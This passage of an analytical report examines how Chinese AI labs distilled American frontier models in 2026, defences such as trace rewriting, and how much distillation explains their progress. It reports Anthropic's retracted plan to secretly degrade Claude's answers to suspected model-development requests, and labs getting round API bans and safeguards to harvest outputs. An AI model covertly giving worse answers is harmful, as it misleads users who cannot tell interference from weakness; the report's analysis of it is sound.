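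TARS is harder to notice by some measures than by others. After TARS deleted five sentences, the wording of the MATH traces stayed much closer to the original than it did under antidistillation sampling at its mildest setting. But the shortened text was less predictable to a separate language model, and a model that graded readability gave it 4.34, compared with 4.44 for antidistillation sampling and 4.62 for the unedited traces. After TARS deleted 30 sentences, the grade fell to 2.56. The deleted sentences are also among those a customer would most want when checking the model's reasoning.

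Rewriting the whole trace can have a stronger effect. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced student models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. But Allouah and colleagues found that this kind of defence can greatly reduce the quality of the traces. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the general problem that unnatural traces are harder to imitate but less useful to legitimate users.

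### Weakened answers and withheld models

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly weaken Claude's answers to requests that seemed to be about developing frontier language models. It planned to respond visibly to suspected distillation. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the hidden measures would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

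Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert argued that one misplaced part of an otherwise comprehensive policy can badly damage the whole safety effort. The objection is strong because a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or the company has interfered, so a student writing a thesis on training methods could draw false conclusions from the results.

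Anthropic soon apologised, in a statement that Willison (2026) also quotes. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because they must withstand probing by outsiders. Invisible ones had let it release the model sooner with few false positives, but it now called this the wrong trade-off and said users should know what safeguards exist. Labs that alter reasoning traces face the same choice. Announcing the changes lets distillers know to look for a way round them, but keeping them secret means honest customers may unknowingly rely on altered reasoning.

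A lab can instead openly refuse requests in a sensitive subject. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Refusing cybersecurity requests also makes a model less useful to people who defend computer systems, because defenders and attackers need much the same skill to find flaws.

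The strictest option is to withhold the model from general sale. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil the model. But this prevents everyone else from using the model, and the lab loses the revenue they would have brought in. Restricted access can also fail. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key for several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks.

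### Government measures

Labs have asked the American government for help. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments a memo on adversarial distillation of American AI models. The same month, the House of Representatives received a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommends ways for American developers to detect and prevent distillation. Tom's Hardware judged that these would make distillation harder and more expensive but are unlikely to work everywhere. Sanctions could in principle reach a company that buys transcripts without ever opening an account. Some lawmakers were trying to introduce sanctions, but their efforts had produced nothing official as of that September report.

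Any such law would have to separate misconduct from ordinary distillation, a distinction Lambert had already urged. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab reportedly used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for Inkling. A broad ban could cover such work, while enforcing a narrow one would require evidence of who collected the outputs and how they used them.

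China rejected the American accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers.

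## How much of the catching up distillation explains

The claim that distillation explains how Chinese developers keep up with American ones rests on three premises: that the Chinese companies collected frontier models' outputs on a very large scale, that training on such outputs greatly improves a model, and that without them the companies would be much further behind. These premises are separate, because a developer could collect a lot of text and learn little from it, or learn a lot from it but have had another way to learn the same things.

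### How much text the followers collected

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it was accusing seven, and its counts for five of them totaled about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
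| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | | |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran through all three months. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

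The two counts don't give a growth rate, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Even so, Lambert had dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as a small experiment, and on an average day in that July fortnight DeepSeek sent almost six times that number. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the American think tank SCSP, gives a different total, 44.8 million, because it adds a June accusation against Alibaba to the February counts and leaves out the September ones.

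Lambert assumed in Interconnects that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, and the September counts for all five companies would come to between 1.9 and 4.75 trillion. That would be roughly 95 to 240 times the 20 billion tokens the Allen Institute used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3.

The usable amount must be far smaller. In an agent session, the software typically resends the whole conversation at every step, so a twenty-step programming task can count as twenty exchanges while producing only one transcript. Some of the traffic came from ordinary customers. Anthropic says that in ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it already had. Lambert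 thinks this is typical, and that most distillation uses many tokens to turn existing data into a small amount of good training text.

Even so, the companies probably had enough data. If Alibaba kept only one token in a hundred, it would have 15 to 38 billion, between about the size of Olmo 3's dataset and nearly twice that. By the same estimate, Xiaomi would have 4 to 10 billion tokens in total, before any filtering.

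All these counts come from a competitor, and SCSP describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and by comparing the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. An ordinary reseller's customers would be unlikely to move together so quickly.

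Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72B Qwen model. An earlier Reuters review, reported in Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents. One described a Chinese army unit that had GPT-3.5 summarise source code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. These documents show that training on US models' outputs is common and often done openly, but they mostly concern small specialised models and contain little about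 Kimi K3 or the larger Qwen models.

Moonshot replied in July that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. It thereby denied that distillation made the model good, but did not directly deny collecting Claude's outputs. China's Ministry of Commerce went further in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. It also called them a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models, and argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

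### What the text was worth

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development in their September advisory, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large campaign shows only that a company expects some benefit. Lambert points out that getting round an API ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and that a company pays for an API only as it uses it. A modest benefit is therefore enough to justify a large campaign. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Moonshot, which he thinks would clearly distil Claude even if it helped only a little.

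Anthropic has better evidence of a large effect. It says that in its own research, distillation made models significantly better at programming, reasoning and agent tasks, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It hasn't published the numbers, so nobody can tell whether a developer with a strong training programme would gain as much as Anthropic's test models did.

Toner told the Senate in April that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they follow so quickly. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the skill of Chinese researchers. The publicly reported total at the time was 16 million exchanges, and she acknowledged that the size of the benefit was unclear from public information.

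Lambert gives a more technical reason for doubt in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post from the summer of 2026. He argues that distillation has come to matter less as reinforcement learning has come to supply more of a leading model's ability, now much of it. Claude's text can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation mainly helps earlier, in the fine-tuning that prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that it helps most when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. After the fine-tuning, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning to get near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

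This argument is incomplete, because a training stage that adds few points itself can determine whether a later stage works. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Suppose a model solves each problem in a new field 0.5 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts at each. It will solve about 4 per cent of the problems at least once. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises the success rate to only 10 per cent, it will solve about 57 per cent at least once. The model can then learn from about fifteen times as many problems, although the fine-tuning added less than 10 points. The developer would attribute most of the eventual score to reinforcement learning, but would have reached that score much later without the traces.

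The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect as a teacher. Moonshot could have fine-tuned on Fable's traces in five weeks, but that would have left little time for the reinforcement learning that normally follows. Mowshowitz suspects Fable was the main source. The timing doesn't rule out older Claude models as teachers, and Moonshot had already conducted 3.4 million exchanges with them by February.

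Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Mowshowitz similarly thinks it is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. He adds that a preliminary estimate puts Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so there is no sudden jump for Fable's outputs to explain.

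The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, since a student may copy its teacher's popular skills and miss others. But the agencies list mathematics among the skills that Moonshot distilled, so if the distillation worked, Kimi K3 should be good at mathematics. Training mainly for popular benchmarks would also produce the same uneven results, with or without a teacher.

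### Distillation against a tenfold gap in computing power

In April, Epoch AI asked what could make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with less computing power can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. A method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

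Epoch AI concludes that rich labs probably have the advantage in invention, if anyone does. Inventors need chips to test ideas, and some inventions, including the transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger efficiency gains in bigger models. Rich labs can also pay more. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. However, a shortage of chips can encourage invention, as with DeepSeek's GRPO, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

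Moonshot's own figures fit this conclusion. The company says Kimi K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Aschenbrenner and Amodei estimated that methods across the field improve by a factor of 3.2 or 4 a year. The measures may not match exactly, but a gain of 2.5 times in a year would help Moonshot roughly keep pace, not close a gap. Moonshot also credits the gain partly to better "data recipes", so the figure doesn't separate the effect of its architecture from that of whatever it learned from other models.

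A lab with enough staff and chips can copy methods very quickly. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But rich labs also read Chinese papers, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. An effect of that size doesn't suggest that borrowed ideas can replace nine-tenths of a budget, although the study measured market value rather than computing power.

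A follower that learns from others' methods should also need fewer experiments of its own, so a larger share of its research computing should go into final training runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. With so few companies to compare, the result is inconclusive.

Training on a stronger model's outputs is the only way of catching up that clearly favours poorer labs, because leading labs have no better model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates from three kinds of evidence that it reduces the computation a developer needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

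| Evidence | Saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen students of R1 | several-fold on GPQA Diamond, more than a hundredfold on MATH | depends on the benchmark |
| Olmo 3 | 6 times fewer training tokens than the best open models of its size | distillation was only one of its methods |
| OpenAI's mini models | probably several times fewer parameters than the originals | sizes inferred from speed, and larger losses on some tests |

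The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini is the most favourable to distillation. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56 per cent of the time. But OpenAI owns both models, so it could train the smaller one on GPT-5's probabilities, which an API customer can't do. The models distilled from R1 are closer to an outsider's position because, according to DeepSeek's paper, they learned from text alone, although Epoch AI's notes describe them as trained on R1's probabilities.

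Epoch AI calls its conclusion a weak guess. The three savings are measured in different units, and all of them are for small models that imitate larger ones. Kimi K3 is huge, so the savings may not carry over to it.

If a saving of this size did carry over, it would be worth a number of months. A lab that loses it has to wait until progress makes up the difference:

months lost = 12 × log(saving) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

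The table uses Amodei's estimate that methods improve fourfold a year. In the last column, the lab's stock of chips also triples each year, so its effective computing power grows twelvefold.

| Saving from distillation | Months lost, methods improving | Months lost, methods and chips improving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| 6 times | 15.5 | 8.7 |

Followers are now perhaps three to seven months behind, so a fourfold saving would mean that distillation had cut their lag by roughly half or more. That is a large effect, but distillation is far from the only thing keeping these companies near the frontier, since a lab without chips or engineers would be years behind. The figures are also upper estimates in one respect, because they assume that a lab cut off from Claude would find no substitute.

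### One lab with a teacher and one without

Two hypothetical labs have the same base model. Lab A can buy as many of Claude's answers as it likes, with full reasoning traces, and can fine-tune on them. It has no software for reinforcement learning, no set of problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and nobody who has run a large training job. Lab B has the software, the problems, the experienced staff and plenty of chips, but no outputs from any stronger model.

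Lab A, which trains on Claude's text, will have a good model within weeks. DeepSeek's 32B student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME 2024 through fine-tuning alone. Lab A's model will do worse on long agent tasks because it hasn't been trained on its own attempts. Lab A also can't automatically select Claude's correct answers, so its model will struggle to surpass Claude, and the lab will have to collect more text each time Anthropic releases a better model.

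Lab B will start slowly and may get stuck in fields where its model almost never succeeds. But R1-Zero nearly matched R1 on the same contest without a teacher's traces. Lab B can also use its first reasoning model as a teacher for its next one, as DeepSeek did. Only a lack of talent, data or chips would then stop it from passing Claude.

The leading Chinese developers resemble both labs, so it is hard to say what share of their success comes from distillation. Suppose a model would score 20 with neither the teacher nor the training infrastructure, 40 with either one alone, and 80 with both. Removing either one would lose 40 of the 60 points gained, so either could be credited with two-thirds of the improvement. The agencies can therefore be right that these companies would lose a great deal without outputs from American models, and Lambert can also be right that most of the work goes into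 things other than distillation.

Without access to Claude, Lab B could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 and learn from that instead, and it might still pick up some of Claude's habits that way. A company that loses access to Claude therefore loses only the difference in benefit between the best closed teacher and the best open one. Lambert also notes that the strongest teacher is often not the best one.

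### The crackdown of autumn 2026

American labs considerably strengthened their defences against distillation between June and November 2026, which created something like a natural experiment. If the followers' progress had depended on frontier outputs, it should have slowed.

Early reports suggest that safeguards against distillation have slowed some Chinese labs. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source says the safeguards have slowed Moonshot too. Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Claude's and GPT's outputs became harder to get.

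This is the best evidence that cutting off a teacher model harms the lab that was using it, but it comes from anonymous people, and for GLM-5.5 from only one. That person said the safeguards were only partly to blame for the delay. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind its predecessors, and a jump of that size can itself cause delays. Staff at a company that is running late also have a reason to blame an outsider. Moonshot's move to new teachers shows that Google's and Meta's models were useful enough to justify switching, and the move reduced what the company lost.

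Both companies also kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It uses the company's existing 750-billion-parameter design, and Z.ai says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. Lambert was discussing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on his podcast by 25 October. That model is one of the closest any follower has come to the frontier, but Moonshot may have gathered its training data before the defences improved.

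A second change complicated the experiment on 19 November, when a new American rule took effect. It requires overseas data centres to get a licence before they supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips, with a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA.

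The rule came too late to explain much of GLM-5.5's failure to appear in November, but it could cause later delays, and those would not be evidence about distillation. The Business Times' source said the rule might push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly abroad, and a person who knows its operations expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Kimi K4 might then not appear until the middle of 2027.

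In an interview with VOA, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a way to distinguish the effects of distillation from those of access to chips. Defences against distillation should affect the later stages of training, which produce the smaller updates that companies release between flagship models. A loss of chips should mainly affect pretraining, and therefore the flagship models.

### What releases in 2027 could show

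Given Chan's distinction, the updates released before 17 February are especially informative, because existing overseas suppliers can still operate and an update needs no new base model. If these updates fall further behind in programming and agent work, the skills for which these companies used Claude most, the likely reason is weaker access to teacher models. If the updates keep up and only the flagship models fall behind, chips are a better explanation.

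After February, companies with different sources of chips can be compared. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its chips. American labs are trying to stop all four from distilling their models. If only Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind, the chip rule is probably the cause. If all four fall behind by a similar amount, reduced access to distillation becomes a more plausible cause, although Z.ai and DeepSeek could also be held back by poor performance from Huawei's chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

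These comparisons would work best on private tests, and they would need time, because blocking Alibaba's accounts doesn't stop it from training on whatever it saved from 151 million exchanges. Those transcripts should gradually lose value as new Claude models learn to do things the old ones couldn't, so the defences might have a small effect in January and a larger one by the summer.

How long any slowdown lasts matters as much as its size. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation is a crutch. Xu argues that companies that depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off would give American labs a short-term advantage but might produce stronger competitors later. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers also worried about depending on other people's breakthroughs.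 If the Chinese labs fall behind in early 2027 and recover by the end of the year without new access to Claude or GPT, distillation will have saved them months of work they could have done themselves. If they keep falling behind even with enough chips, distillation will have contributed more to their progress than Lambert thinks.
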